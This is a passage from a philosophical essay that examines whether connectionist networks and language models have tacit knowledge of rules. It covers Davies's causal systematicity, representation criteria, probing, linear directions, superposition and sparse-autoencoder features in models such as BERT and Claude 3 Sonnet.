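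Smolensky's view can explain why many children say "went" correctly at first, later say "goed" or "wented", and eventually return to "went". On his account, a young child knows few verbs, most of them irregular, and with these her weights reliably produce "went". When she learns many regular verbs, strong new connections push every verb towards "-ed", and she needs much practice before other connections cancel this for "go". If she had stored "the past tense of 'go' is 'went'" as a separate item, it would be surprising for her to lose it. But the traditional explanation is that she learns the rule "add -ed" and for a while it takes precedence over the stored item. The errors fit both accounts, so they don't show that minds lack strict rules. Smolensky himself said he was formulating his hypotheses, not arguing for their scientific merit, and that a substantial test was probably at least a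 decade away.

In *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought* (1991), Davies also argued that there is at least an apparent conflict between connectionism and our ordinary view of ourselves as thinkers. That view, on which we have concepts and make inferences, supports the idea of a language of thought, which conflicts with connectionism. If Davies is right, either these networks are wrong as models of thinking or our ordinary view is mistaken. Schröder accused this argument of begging the question. The argument about coffee doesn't depend on this one, because it concerns what causes a network's responses, whether or not human thought works the same way.

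### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from related abilities

A more famous attack on connectionism, which Fodor and Pylyshyn made in 1988, is easy to confuse with Davies's because it too is about "systematicity". Their systematicity is a relation between abilities. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Martínez-Manrique, in *Systematicity and Conceptual Pluralism*, breaks their argument into an empirical claim, an explanatory claim, a definition and a dilemma:

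- Many of our abilities to think come in related groups of this kind.
- The only plausible explanation is a language of thought, in which the meaning of a thought depends on its parts and how they combine.
- Having representations of this kind is what defines a classical system, one that works on symbols as a conventional program does.
- If networks lack such representations, they cannot explain the related abilities. If networks have them, they are just a way of building a classical system.

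Davies starts from the transitions that a system already makes and asks what causes them. A system could have the related abilities and still fail his test. A list with an entry for every sentence would cover both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", but the two responses would have no cause in common. Fodor and Pylyshyn would not accept the list as an explanation either, since its author could as easily have left one sentence out. A system could also pass Davies's test without having the related abilities. A device might have a single mechanism for "John" as the subject of a sentence, but no way of taking "John" as the object. Its responses to sentences about what John does would all have a common cause, but it could not process "Mary loves John".

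Connectionists made several replies to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Smolensky said that their argument works only against networks that give each item its own unit. In a distributed network, the pattern for "cup with coffee" does have parts for the cup and the coffee, although their boundaries are vague and they change with context. He also worked on tensor products, a method for building more exact structure into vectors. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed connectionists did without structured representations, when many had tried to put them into networks. The philosopher Tim van Gelder (1990) argued that a representation need not literally contain its parts, the way a written sentence contains words, as long as there are general and reliable procedures for recovering the parts and putting them together again.

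Martínez-Manrique thinks connectionists never met the challenge, and he points out that they disagree about which reply works best. Some replies might succeed without answering Davies's argument. For example, a procedure might reliably recover "John" from a network's vectors even though the network doesn't use anything like that procedure when it responds to them. The vectors would then have the structure van Gelder wanted, but that structure would not cause the responses.

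### Ramsey, Stich and Garon on separate beliefs

A third argument of the period concerns beliefs. Suppose a woman believes that it will rain and that she promised to return a friend's umbrella, and she takes the umbrella when she goes out. We ordinarily suppose that she may have taken it because of only one of these beliefs, although she held both. Ramsey, Stich and Garon, in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), called the assumption behind this "propositional modularity". Egan (1995), in *Folk psychology and cognitive architecture*, reports that it means beliefs are functionally discrete states that have meaning and play a causal role. In a network that holds all its information in the same weights, no separate state seems to correspond to either belief. Ramsey and his co-authors concluded that if the mind is a network of this sort, there are no beliefs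 as we ordinarily understand them, a position known as eliminativism. Stich later described their target as "certain sorts of connectionist models", so their claim did not cover every network.

Ramsey and his co-authors start, like Davies, from the premise that distributed networks lack separate parts with separate jobs, but their standard for beliefs differs from his standard for tacit knowledge. List, the reader with 125 entries, easily meets the standard for beliefs because each entry is separate from the others, has a meaning, and causes one response. He still has no tacit knowledge of the letter-sound rules. Syst has it, even though her mechanisms need not represent anything. So finding that a network stores a particular fact in a particular place would be good evidence against them, but it would leave open whether the network knows any general rule.

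Egan rejected the eliminativist conclusion. Unlike several earlier defenders of everyday psychology, she did not rely on denying that it is a theory about the inner causes of behaviour. Davies could not have denied that tacit knowledge concerns inner causes, because he had defined it in causal terms.

### Clark's rogue models

The philosopher Andy Clark looked for a way to combine connectionism with real knowledge of rules. In *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990), he called Smolensky's position "Newtonian". On this position, a theory of competence, such as a grammar, describes an idealised part of what a network does, but explicit or tacit knowledge of the theory isn't why the network does it. Clark contrasted this with "rogue" models, which have two systems, or one system with two aspects, and one of the two embodies the knowledge that the theory sets out.

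Such a model could meet Davies's constraints in one part even if processing were distributed everywhere else. So finding distributed representations somewhere in a system is not enough to show that the whole system lacks tacit knowledge. This does not refute Davies's argument, because the part that knows the rules would have to be one the argument doesn't apply to.

### Networks that read aloud

Psychologists were already arguing about whether readers have two such systems. The traditional "dual route" model of reading aloud has one route that retrieves the pronunciations of known words and another that works them out from letter-sound rules. Seidenberg and McClelland claimed in 1989 that one network could do both jobs. Their network had three layers, no list of words and no rules, and it learned from examples of written words and their sounds. The psychologist Sally Andrews describes what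 happened next in *What connectionist models can (and cannot) tell us* and discusses it in light of Davies's 1990 paper.

The best test was to give the network invented words, which it could not have memorised. Seidenberg and McClelland reported success because its error scores differed between invented words that people find easy and those they find hard. Besner and colleagues (1990) checked whether the network activated the right output units, and by this stricter standard it did very badly. They suggested that it had at most learned to do what the first route does, and that its failure showed the need for a second.

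Andrews suspects that the input code caused the failure. The network used a variant of a scheme that codes each letter together with its neighbours, in groups of three. The "m" in "mat" and the "m" in "mint" have different neighbours, so the scheme didn't ensure that the letter would activate the same units in both words. The same problem arises in the example of coffee in the cup and coffee in the can, but here it concerns a network that someone had built.

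In 1993 Plaut and McClelland presented a revised network that read invented words well and still read real words accurately. They had trained it on nearly the same vocabulary as the earlier network, so a shortage of examples cannot fully explain the earlier failure. But they had both given each letter or letter group its own input unit in each position and added connections that let the network settle into stable patterns. They attributed the improvement to the stable patterns. Andrews considers it just as plausible that the new input code caused all of the improvement, and notes that nobody had yet systematically compared different codes while keeping the rest of the network the same.

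If Andrews is right, the episode supports Davies's view that shared properties in the input matter, but it does not show that the revised network knew the rules. A network can have a separate input unit for each letter and still use a separate mechanism for each word, as the list-like network with 125 middle units does. Reading invented words well is evidence against that arrangement, but it does not show that there is exactly one mechanism for each rule. Andrews mentions that the patterns inside the revised network seemed to divide into components, particularly for regular words, which is more direct evidence.

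Some patients with brain damage, said to have surface dyslexia, can still read aloud by the rules although their knowledge of particular words is impaired. Supporters of the dual route model took this as conclusive evidence against any network that does not separate knowledge of the rules from knowledge of particular words. These patients do provide the kind of evidence Evans asked for. The evidence suggests that reading by rule has a separate cause, but it does not show whether that cause has a separate part for each rule.

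### Typical networks or all networks?

Davies's argument cannot apply to every network, because some clearly pass his test. The network with 15 connections, one for each letter-sound rule, is an artificial example, but Andrews describes a more serious one. In a family of reading models, the designers build in a unit for each word and a unit for each of various parts of words. Every word that contains a given part activates that part's unit. Following Davies's 1990 paper, Andrews counts these models as knowing rules in the sense that components of the input have a causal role in determining the output, even though the models contain no explicit rules.

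The argument therefore applies only to networks in which the pattern for a concept varies so much that no usable property is common to all its versions. Smolensky gave reasons to expect such variation, but he made up the coffee features for illustration and admitted that there were no general answers yet about what features the units represent. In many models of the time, the researchers chose the input features, so they partly decided whether the inputs shared a property, as the two reading networks show.

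Whether a process has a common cause also depends on where we take it to begin. In the toy network, the unit for "coffee" could not support tacit knowledge because the transitions ended there. Suppose we add another layer, so that this unit leads to further answers, such as "people drink it" and "it keeps you awake". The unit is active for coffee in the cup, in the can and on the tree, and it now lies between the inputs and the answers. If we cut its connection to "it keeps you awake", the network loses that answer for all three. The early part of the network still lacks a common cause, but the later part has one. Davies could reply that hidden layers usually have distributed representations too, so the pattern for coffee may go on varying however many layers we add. That may be true of many networks, but it is a claim about what training produces, so we can check it only by examining trained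 networks.

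## Do a network's states represent anything?

In his argument about coffee, Davies assumed that the patterns for coffee in a cup and coffee in a can both represent coffee. This was stipulated for the toy network, whose features came with labels, but nobody labels the units of a trained language model. Budding still finds it reasonable to conclude that such a model meets the semantic constraint, because its inputs and outputs are words, which refer to things by convention.

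### Meaning lent by users

On this view, the meaning comes from the people who write the prompts and read the answers, and they could interpret the same network in different ways. We took the inputs of the small network with 15 connections as letters and its outputs as sounds. But a hotel could connect the same network to 15 buttons and 15 lamps, so that each button lights the lamp of a different room. The network would then conform to rules about rooms, although nothing inside it had changed.

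Even if a network's states get their meaning only from users' interpretation, that meaning is enough to sort the network's transitions into patterns. Users can tell, for example, that "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" belong to the same pattern. Whether one mechanism handles both prompts is a causal question, and the users' interpretation doesn't affect the answer.

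The meaning that users lend is not enough if we want to explain the transitions by what the internal states represent, as Davies's later account does. For example, we might say that the model answers "Paris" because one of its states represents the tower as being in Paris. Users never read that state, so they have not lent it a meaning. The same problem arises if we look for a common cause only in the later part of a network, because the inputs to that part are activation vectors, which have no conventional meaning.

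### Do a model's words refer?

Some critics doubt that even a model's words mean anything. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a model trained only on the form of language cannot learn how form relates to meaning. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a similar worry about symbolic programs in 1990. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière recount Harnad's example of a learner who knows no language and has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. The learner can look up any sign but finds only more signs and cannot connect them to the world.

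Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that a word can refer to something even if the speaker knows almost nothing about it. Their example is Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would say nothing about anyone. Luke's word is connected to Peano through a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. His one belief about Peano can't make that connection, since it fits Gödel better.

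This view, on which reference depends on facts outside the speaker's head, is called externalism. It implies that a model's training text is more than bare form, because the words in it already have a history of use. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore ask whether a model belongs to the community that uses those words. They think its ordinary-looking conversation is some evidence that it does, but they don't claim to have settled the matter. They also distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself refers to anything.

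*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that externalism does not show that intentions are unnecessary for meaning, because a speaker can intend to talk about something without knowing what it is like. Luke knows next to nothing about Peano but still intends to talk about him, whereas a model may not intend to talk about anyone.

This dispute hardly affects the weak reading of Davies's constraint. The person who types a prompt has the usual intentions, so the input has a meaning on either view, and a reader can take the output "Paris" as the name of the city. The stronger reading would not follow even if Mandelkern and Linzen were right. According to *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), externalists hold that what a word refers to does not depend on how it figures in internal computations. If so, a model that had memorised every sentence separately could refer to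 Paris just as well as one with a single mechanism for the Eiffel Tower, and we could not infer anything about a model's states from what its words refer to.

### How training could give a state its content

Coelho Mollo and Millière address the states directly. They distinguish five things that people mean by "grounding" a representation, such as linking it to perception or to other words. The one they consider essential is referential grounding, the link between a representation and the thing it is about. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, a state has this link if it meets two conditions:

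- The state carries information about something in the world, perhaps through a long chain of causes.
- Evolution, learning or training selected the state because carrying that information helped the system.

A language model can meet the first condition through its training text. People saw the Eiffel Tower in Paris and wrote about it, others repeated what they wrote, and training made the model's states vary with the content of that text. A similarly indirect chain connects most people to quarks or ancient cities.

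The second condition is harder to meet. Training on text prediction rewards a model for matching the text, whether or not the text is true. If every document placed the tower in Rome, the loss would favour "Rome". One could therefore say that the state's function is to track what people write about the tower, not where it is. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main reply is that developers also fine-tune chatbots to give accurate answers. This fine-tuning favours "Paris" because the tower is in Paris, so it selects states for carrying information about the world.

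They argue more tentatively that text prediction alone is sometimes enough for grounding. The legal moves in a board game depend on where the pieces are, so a state that tracks the board helps a model predict them. Experiments on such models have found states like this that affect the output. Adding a camera or a robot body does not guarantee grounding, because training might select a model's states only for tracking patterns in the pixels.

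One objection to the fine-tuning argument is that people decide which answers count as accurate, so if they share a mistaken belief, training will reward the mistake. Training may therefore select states for tracking what the raters believe. But if this objection applies to every learner who depends on others, it rules out too much. A pupil whose teachers correct her statements about quarks is learning about quarks, even though the teachers could be wrong. The pupil can also learn in other ways, however, while a model trained on text depends entirely on what people have written or approved. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but says the problem is unsolved.

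A more basic doubt is whether a state can have any meaning of its own because it is useful to somebody. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) compares a thermometer with a warm rock. Both carry information about temperature, but only the thermometer has the function of representing it. It is less clear whether the thermometer represents temperature in itself or only for the people who read it. A network's internal state differs from a thermometer in that later layers respond to it whether or not any person does, so if a representation needs a reader, the later layers may be that reader.

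Even if training does give the states content, that content may not match human concepts. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that it could be partly or wholly "alien", because a model may track whatever helps with prediction or reward. A state active for prompts about the Eiffel Tower might represent something like "famous sight, likely to be followed by the name of a capital", even if users describe it as representing the tower. Smolensky's dimension shift raised the same possibility for much smaller networks.

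### Explanation as the test

One can also leave open where meaning comes from and ask whether positing representations explains anything. The philosopher Rosa Cao defends representational pragmatism, the view that positing a representation is justified by the explanations it supports. Budding's 2025 dissertation, *What do language models know when they know language?*, uses Cao's account to decide when a pattern of activity in a language model counts as an explanatory representation. This goes further than the appeal to conventional meaning, which covers only the words in the model's input and output.

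One might object that this makes representation a matter of the observer's convenience. But such explanations can fail. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, whose approach is close to Cao's, allows that talk of models representing language may turn out to be entirely misleading. We might be able to explain a model only by its arithmetic or by a summary of its inputs and outputs, with no useful description in between. What pragmatism needs is a way to find out, and Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the inputs:

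- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: an activation vector can, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly.

Harding regards these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete definition. They are relative to a task that the researcher specifies, so Harding can set the grounding problem aside. She argues that the criteria would still be useful if that problem were solved, because we could know that models can represent the world without knowing which features they represent.

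### A state that marks the subject as plural

Grammatical number is a manageable test of the criteria. In an example Harding discusses, BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words, has to complete the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us" with "waves" or "wave". The verb must agree with "man", although "children" is nearer. If the sentence began with "The men", the right answer would be "wave". The question is whether some state in BERT represents the subject as singular or plural.

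To test for information, a researcher trains a probe, a small separate classifier that takes the activation vector as input and estimates the probability that the subject is plural. She then tries it on new sentences. In the notation of information theory, with Z for the subject's number and h for the vector,

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the subject's grammatical number before seeing the vector, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. If half the subjects are plural, H(Z) is one bit. A probe that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of about 0.15 bits. The remaining uncertainty can't be greater than that loss, so the vector carries at least about 0.85 bits of information about the subject's number.

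But a probe may find information that the model does not use. *Use and usability* (2026) makes the same point about brains: information that never reaches other areas plays no part in producing or explaining behaviour. To test for use, Harding changes the vector so that probes become uncertain about number, while probes for other properties give nearly the same answers as before. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If it uses the information about number, the change should move both towards 50%. A shift to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would not be evidence of use, because it changes the tense but not the number.

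The second half of the test requires the change to leave other properties alone, because one vector carries information about many things. An imprecise change might destroy BERT's information about which noun is the subject. BERT would then no longer choose reliably between "waves" and "wave", even if it still encoded each noun's number correctly, and the researcher would draw the wrong conclusion.

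There is good evidence that BERT meets the first two criteria. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023) found that changing BERT's vectors along particular directions predictably affected its choice of verb form. Information about the subject's number starts mainly in the subject's embedding, spreads to other positions in the middle layers, and reaches the position of the missing verb in the upper layers. The experiments don't show whether other cues, such as which words usually go together, also affect the verb in more natural text.

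Suppose BERT wrongly chooses "wave" as the verb for "the man with the children". Its state would misrepresent the subject if it marked the subject as plural, but not if it carried no clear information about the subject's number. Harding's test is to change the state so that it marks the subject as singular. If "waves" then becomes more probable, the false marking helps to explain the mistake. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a case of this kind in a small network that compares pairs of inputs. One part of the network treats two different inputs as the same, and the network gives the wrong answer.

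*Representation in large language models* (2025) criticises Harding for tying representation to a task, which makes the resulting claims less general. It also drops the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that misrepresentation alone explains nothing. The objection about tasks has little force here, since causal systematicity is always relative to a stated pattern. But without the possibility of error, it is hard to distinguish representing something from merely carrying information about it, as the warm rock does.

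A network can meet all three criteria without having a common mechanism. The list-like network with 125 middle units can meet them for the first letter of a string. A probe can recognise an initial "b" by adding up the activations of the 25 units for strings that begin with it. When the input is "bat", we can remove only this information by setting all five units for strings ending in "at", including the one for "bat", to 0.2. The network then produces the last two sounds at full strength and all five possible first sounds equally weakly. If we instead turn on the unit for a string with a different first letter, the network gets the first sound wrong. Its middle layer therefore represents the first letter, even though each string is handled by its own unit.

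The state BERT uses for verb agreement represents a property of the noun, not the number of objects, since "The scissors are on the table" takes a plural verb even if there is only one pair. Language models easily meet the semantic constraint if it requires only that people can assign meanings to the inputs and outputs, but so does List, and so would almost any device that people use to process words. If the constraint requires internal states with contents of their own, there is good evidence that language models meet it for some grammatical properties, at least by a pragmatic standard. Whether they meet it for the location of the Eiffel Tower is disputed, because that depends on whether training can make a state be about the tower and not just about what people write.

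## Can nearby vectors do the work of syntax?

Davies held that one mechanism can handle all the inputs that are alike in meaning only if they share a physical property. Budding keeps his other two constraints but relaxes this one, requiring only that the inputs lie close together as vectors and that the model then process them through a shared mechanism.

### Budding's relaxed constraint

Budding starts from how training arranges word embeddings. In the 1950s the linguists J. R. Firth and Zellig Harris proposed that words found in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, an idea now called the distributional hypothesis. "Coffee" and "tea" both follow "a cup of", so a network that learns to predict text gives them similar vectors. Budding therefore calls the embedding layer "a kind of semantic categorizer". She argues that nearby vectors also lead to similar processing, so a model can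 handle many inputs as one type even if no two share a vector. She considers this functionally equivalent to what Davies wanted from syntax.

She admits it is difficult to confirm that similar inputs take the same path through a model. Her evidence is indirect and comes from experiments in which researchers changed a stored fact and the change carried over to paraphrases. If those experiments reveal a shared mechanism, they support causal systematicity directly. But they don't show that the paraphrases use that mechanism because their vectors are close together, and the syntactic constraint was supposed to explain why they use it.

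Other writers have mostly taken the proposal as given. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), for example, restates Budding's conclusion without disputing it and looks for a counterpart to her notion in a system in which every operation can be inspected. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published critique of the relaxed constraint.

### What the embedding table provides

Budding illustrates Davies's worry with the phrases "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", in which a network is likely to represent "coffee" differently. At the input to a standard transformer, this is not so, because a token's row in the embedding table is the same in every sentence. Budding says that an embedding contains information about a word's context, but at this stage that can only mean the contexts in the training text, which shaped the row. For a repeated token, then, the inputs do share an identical property,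 and Davies's strict constraint needs no relaxing. (Where a model adds a vector for position, the row is still a common term in every sum.)

Sometimes the vectors match exactly in every layer. A position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Eiffel Tower was built by" have the same vector at "Tower". The vector differs for "To see the Eiffel Tower", because "To see" comes before the name.

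However, these exact matches are between tokens, while Davies's constraint concerns meanings. "Bank" has one row whether the sentence is about money or a river, while "coffee" and "espresso" have different rows. Many tokenisers even give "coffee" and "Coffee" separate rows.

Paraphrases raise a further difficulty. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The iron tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built stands in" should both lead to "Paris". At the input, each prompt is a sequence of vectors, not a single point, so we can't simply measure the distance between the two. We could average each prompt's vectors, but then "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" would have exactly the same average. Two prompts can be near each other in a useful sense only after the model has combined their words, which happens in the attention layers. Budding cites research on vectors at later stages of processing,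 so her proposal can be applied to those vectors instead. But the embedding layer, to which she gives the main role, cannot account for paraphrases.

### Close by what measure?

A network can meet Davies's strict constraint and fail the relaxed one, even though the relaxed one sounds weaker. The small network with 15 letter-sound connections is an example. Its inputs for "bat" and "cat" differ at two units, the one for initial "b" and the one for initial "c", while those for "bat" and "bed" differ at four. By overall distance, "bat" is closer to "cat" than to "bed", but the network handles the first letters of "bat" and "bed" through one connection and that of "cat" through another. It therefore meets the strict constraint for initial "b" but fails the relaxed one.

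The two constraints agree on the toy network for coffee, which fails both. Coffee in a cup differs by one feature from burnt toast and from black tea, by two from coffee in a can, and by all five from coffee on a tree. Each kind of coffee is closer to something that isn't coffee than to any other coffee. The network also has no common mechanism.

In trained models, closeness can also mislead because words that occur in similar contexts tend to have close embeddings, even when their meanings differ. "Hot" and "cold" are one example, and "Paris" and "Berlin" are another. A model that treated the words in each pair as one type would confuse hot weather with cold and France's capital with Germany's.

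Closeness also comes in degrees, so we need a threshold for what counts as close enough. A loose threshold would treat the Eiffel Tower and the Brandenburg Gate as the same, while a strict one would separate two wordings of the same question. Counting inputs as close enough whenever they set off the same mechanism would make the constraint empty, as with the lock that opened to five different keys.

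### Shea's clusters

The philosopher Nicholas Shea proposed a way to draw the boundaries long before current language models. *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003) starts with a trained network and the training examples that it classifies correctly. Each example produces an activation vector in a hidden layer, which we can plot as a point. The points often fall into clusters with gaps between them. Shea argues that these clusters, rather than single units, carry content. A cluster represents the property that its examples share and that the examples in other clusters lack, as long as the property is relevant to the network's task. He returned to the question in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (2007).

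One of his examples is NETtalk, a network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained in 1987 to pronounce English text. They grouped the hidden-layer vectors into pairs of nearest neighbours, then grouped each pair with its nearest pair, and so on until they had a tree. The tree's broadest division was between vowels and consonants, although nothing in the network's outputs marked that distinction.

A tree like this suggests an answer to how close is close enough. If we cut it near the top, we get two types, vowels and consonants. If we cut it lower down, we get narrower types of sound. The lack of a single right cut isn't a problem, because causal systematicity is always relative to a pattern, and a broader rule requires broader clusters. Shea doesn't need an absolute scale of distance either. He compares distances within a single layer, relative to the spread of the points there, and he accepts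 that a cluster may have vague edges.

His main argument for clusters is that they explain how networks handle new examples. A new input may produce a vector that never occurred in training, so a list of exact activations does not explain why the network gets it right. If the vector falls into an existing cluster, the cluster explains the success, because the later layers treat the input as they treated the old examples. Clusters also explain some errors. If an input falls into a cluster whose property it lacks, the layer misrepresents it, and the output will usually be wrong.

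Clusters largely meet Fodor's first condition for a syntactic property. Occupying a certain region of activation space is a physical property, though an abstract one, and we can describe the region without saying what it represents. Networks with different wiring may even have matching regions. Shea discusses an experiment by Laakso and Cottrell (2000), who trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into five colours. They used four ways of coding the samples and between one and ten hidden units. The samples had much the same arrangement in every network with at least three hidden units, so two samples close in one of these networks were usually close in the others.

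Fodor's second condition requires a correlation with meaning. The way Shea assigns content to clusters guarantees this correlation for the training examples but not for new ones, so it counts as evidence when new examples fall into the right cluster.

The third condition, that the property determine what happens next, is harder to meet. Shea compares a cluster with a range of voltages in a computer, where anything from 0 to 1.4 volts might count as a 0. But a computer's circuits are built to give the same result for 0.2 volts and 0.9 volts, whereas a layer of a network may pass the difference on. Shea argues that the next layer must treat nearby vectors similarly, whatever its weights, because they are similar starting points for the same calculation. This is too strong, because large weights can magnify small differences. If two vectors differ by 0.1 at one unit and the next layer multiplies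 that activation by 50, the results differ by 5.

Shea proposes to fix this with processing topography analysis. It measures how much a small step from each point changes the next layer's response, then revises the clusters so that none spans a place where the response changes sharply. This makes the third condition more plausible, though the boundaries now depend partly on what the next layer does. The proposal still has content, because the members of a cluster lie together in one region, unlike keys of quite different shapes.

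Another objection is that only the exact activations have causal effects, not the cluster they belong to. Shea replies that the same puzzle arises whenever a system can be described at two levels. A key's atoms turn the lock, for example, but nobody concludes that its shape is irrelevant. For tacit knowledge, we can at least test whether the cluster matters by replacing a vector with another from the same cluster and checking whether the output still follows the rule.

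### A shared direction

Vectors can also have something exactly in common without being close. For example, a unit might have a weight of 1 for the first number in a vector, weights of 0 for the other two, and a constant of −0.8. As before, it turns negative totals into zero.

| Vector | Distance from A | Unit's activation |
|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0.4, 0.1) | 0 | 0.2 |
| B = (1, −0.3, 0.6) | 0.86 | 0.2 |
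| C = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0 |

A is closer to C than to B, but the unit responds the same way to A and B and does not respond to C. If the first number codes for coffee, A might represent coffee in a cup and B coffee on a tree. The other numbers in A and B can vary with the context as much as Smolensky said, and the two vectors still share a property that determines how the unit responds.

The property need not be the activation of a single unit. A direction in the space is given by a list of weights, and a vector's component along it is the sum

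w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

if the squares of the weights add up to 1. With weights of 0.6 and 0.8, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.2, 0.6) both have a component of 0.6, though neither of their two numbers matches. This sum is also what a unit in the next layer calculates before it adds its constant. Each unit therefore responds to one direction and ignores any difference at right angles to it. A network can meet Davies's strict constraint even if no unit has the same activation for all the inputs about coffee, so distributed representation alone does not rule out syntax in his sense.

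A shared component satisfies Fodor's first condition as well as a cluster does, and his third more easily. It is a physical quantity that we can calculate from the vector alone, and a unit with the right weights responds only to it. Whether it correlates with a meaning depends on training. *Deep Systematicity and Connectionist Representation* points out that distributed representations can reflect what they represent "all the way down", because even the simplest of them has internal structure. For example, the vectors for "coffee" and "tea" could share a component for being a drink and differ along others, even though the written words do not look alike.

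Shared directions are too easy to find. Suppose we give each of the 125 three-letter strings a random vector of 1,000 numbers. Because each vector has more numbers than there are strings, we can almost certainly find a direction along which the 25 strings beginning with "b" have a component of 1 and the other 100 have a component of 0. We could do the same for any other 25 strings chosen at random. So the existence of such a direction shows nothing by itself. The direction has to work for inputs that weren't used to find it, and the network has to pass Harding's test of use.

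*Connectionist Languages of Thought* explains that Fodor and Pylyshyn required a language of thought to have sentence-like structure. Directions that pass both tests may still lack this structure. A network that simply added up directions for Mary, John and loving would produce the same vector for "Mary loves John" and "John loves Mary". To tell them apart, it would need something more, such as separate directions for Mary as lover and Mary as beloved.

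### Directions in trained models

Many researchers suspect that language models represent properties as directions, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) distinguish three levels of understanding. A model reaches the first when it has formed a direction that links the different ways one thing can appear. The directions for grammatical number in BERT are one of the better-supported cases.

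In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2024), Park, Choe and Veitch distinguished the claim that a direction predicts a property from the claim that moving along a direction changes the output. They showed that the two can be unified only if we measure lengths and angles in a particular way, which is generally not the ordinary one. This is another reason for caution about closeness, because a model's vectors don't by themselves determine how to measure the distance between them.

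Models also seem to represent many more properties than there are numbers in their vectors. They can do this by superposition, in which the directions that represent properties are not quite at right angles and so interfere with one another. For example, a layer with two units can represent five properties if their directions are spread evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. Elhage and colleagues found in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that small networks learn this arrangement when each property is rarely present.

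Suppose each feature has a unit in the next layer whose weights point in its direction, with a constant of −0.31. The code works when only one feature is active, because only that feature's unit turns on. It gets 1 − 0.31 = 0.69, while the neighbouring units get 0.31 − 0.31 = 0 and the other two get negative totals. But if two features that aren't neighbours are active together, both of their units stay off and the unit for the feature between them turns on, even though that feature is absent. The units for the two active features each get 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, and the unit between them gets 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31.

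Interference is much milder in a large model, because two random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space typically overlap by only about 0.03. Even so, interference means a component may only approximately indicate a property, and the approximation gets worse as more features are active at once. Budding mentions superposition as a reason an intervention on one fact might disturb others. Interference also makes Davies's verdict that claims of tacit knowledge are "approximately correct" relevant again, though in many cases the approximation could be very good.

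To find directions in superposition, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder on a model's activation vectors. It learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and approximates each vector h as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Here the a's are non-negative activations. Training penalises the autoencoder both for errors in the sum and for the total size of the a's, so most of them tend to be zero. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023) used this method to extract more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 units in a small language model. Many features corresponded to something recognisable, such as Arabic script, whereas single units often responded to an odd mixture of things.

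Templeton and colleagues applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). One feature was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When the researchers raised the feature far above its usual level, the model brought the bridge into unrelated answers and described itself as the bridge. The feature is close to what Davies asked for, a property that very differently worded inputs share and that affects what the model does with them. But the experiment does not show that the model's ordinary answers about the bridge depend on the feature, because raising it that far can have effects that its normal activity does not.

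An autoencoder's dictionary also may not divide a model's activity the way the model does. A larger dictionary often replaces one feature with several narrower ones, an effect called feature splitting. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask and colleagues broke features down further by training a second autoencoder on the first one's directions. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. Quine's question of which division is the real one applies here too, and we cannot answer it by choosing a dictionary size.

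Features can also fail to activate where they should. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin and colleagues studied features for the first letters of words, so their results are easy to compare with the rule for initial "b". They found a feature that seemed to stand for words beginning with "s" but was not active for "short", because a separate feature for that word had absorbed its role. This looks like a rule with an exception stored as a list item, but it may be an artefact of the autoencoder. The autoencoder's training penalises activity, which favours using one narrow feature for "short" instead of two. The model itself may still treat "short" like any other word beginning with "s".

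*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) gives a stronger reason for caution. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights and found that, on automated scores, the features were about as easy to interpret as those from trained models. A random network still responds to the words it receives, so its vectors contain patterns that an autoencoder can pick out. Shea thought it absurd to credit an untrained network with contentful states, and he used this to argue against assigning content to single units. The same argument applies to any direction if the only evidence for its content is that people can label it. The evidence is better for the directions in BERT, because changing them alters the verb.

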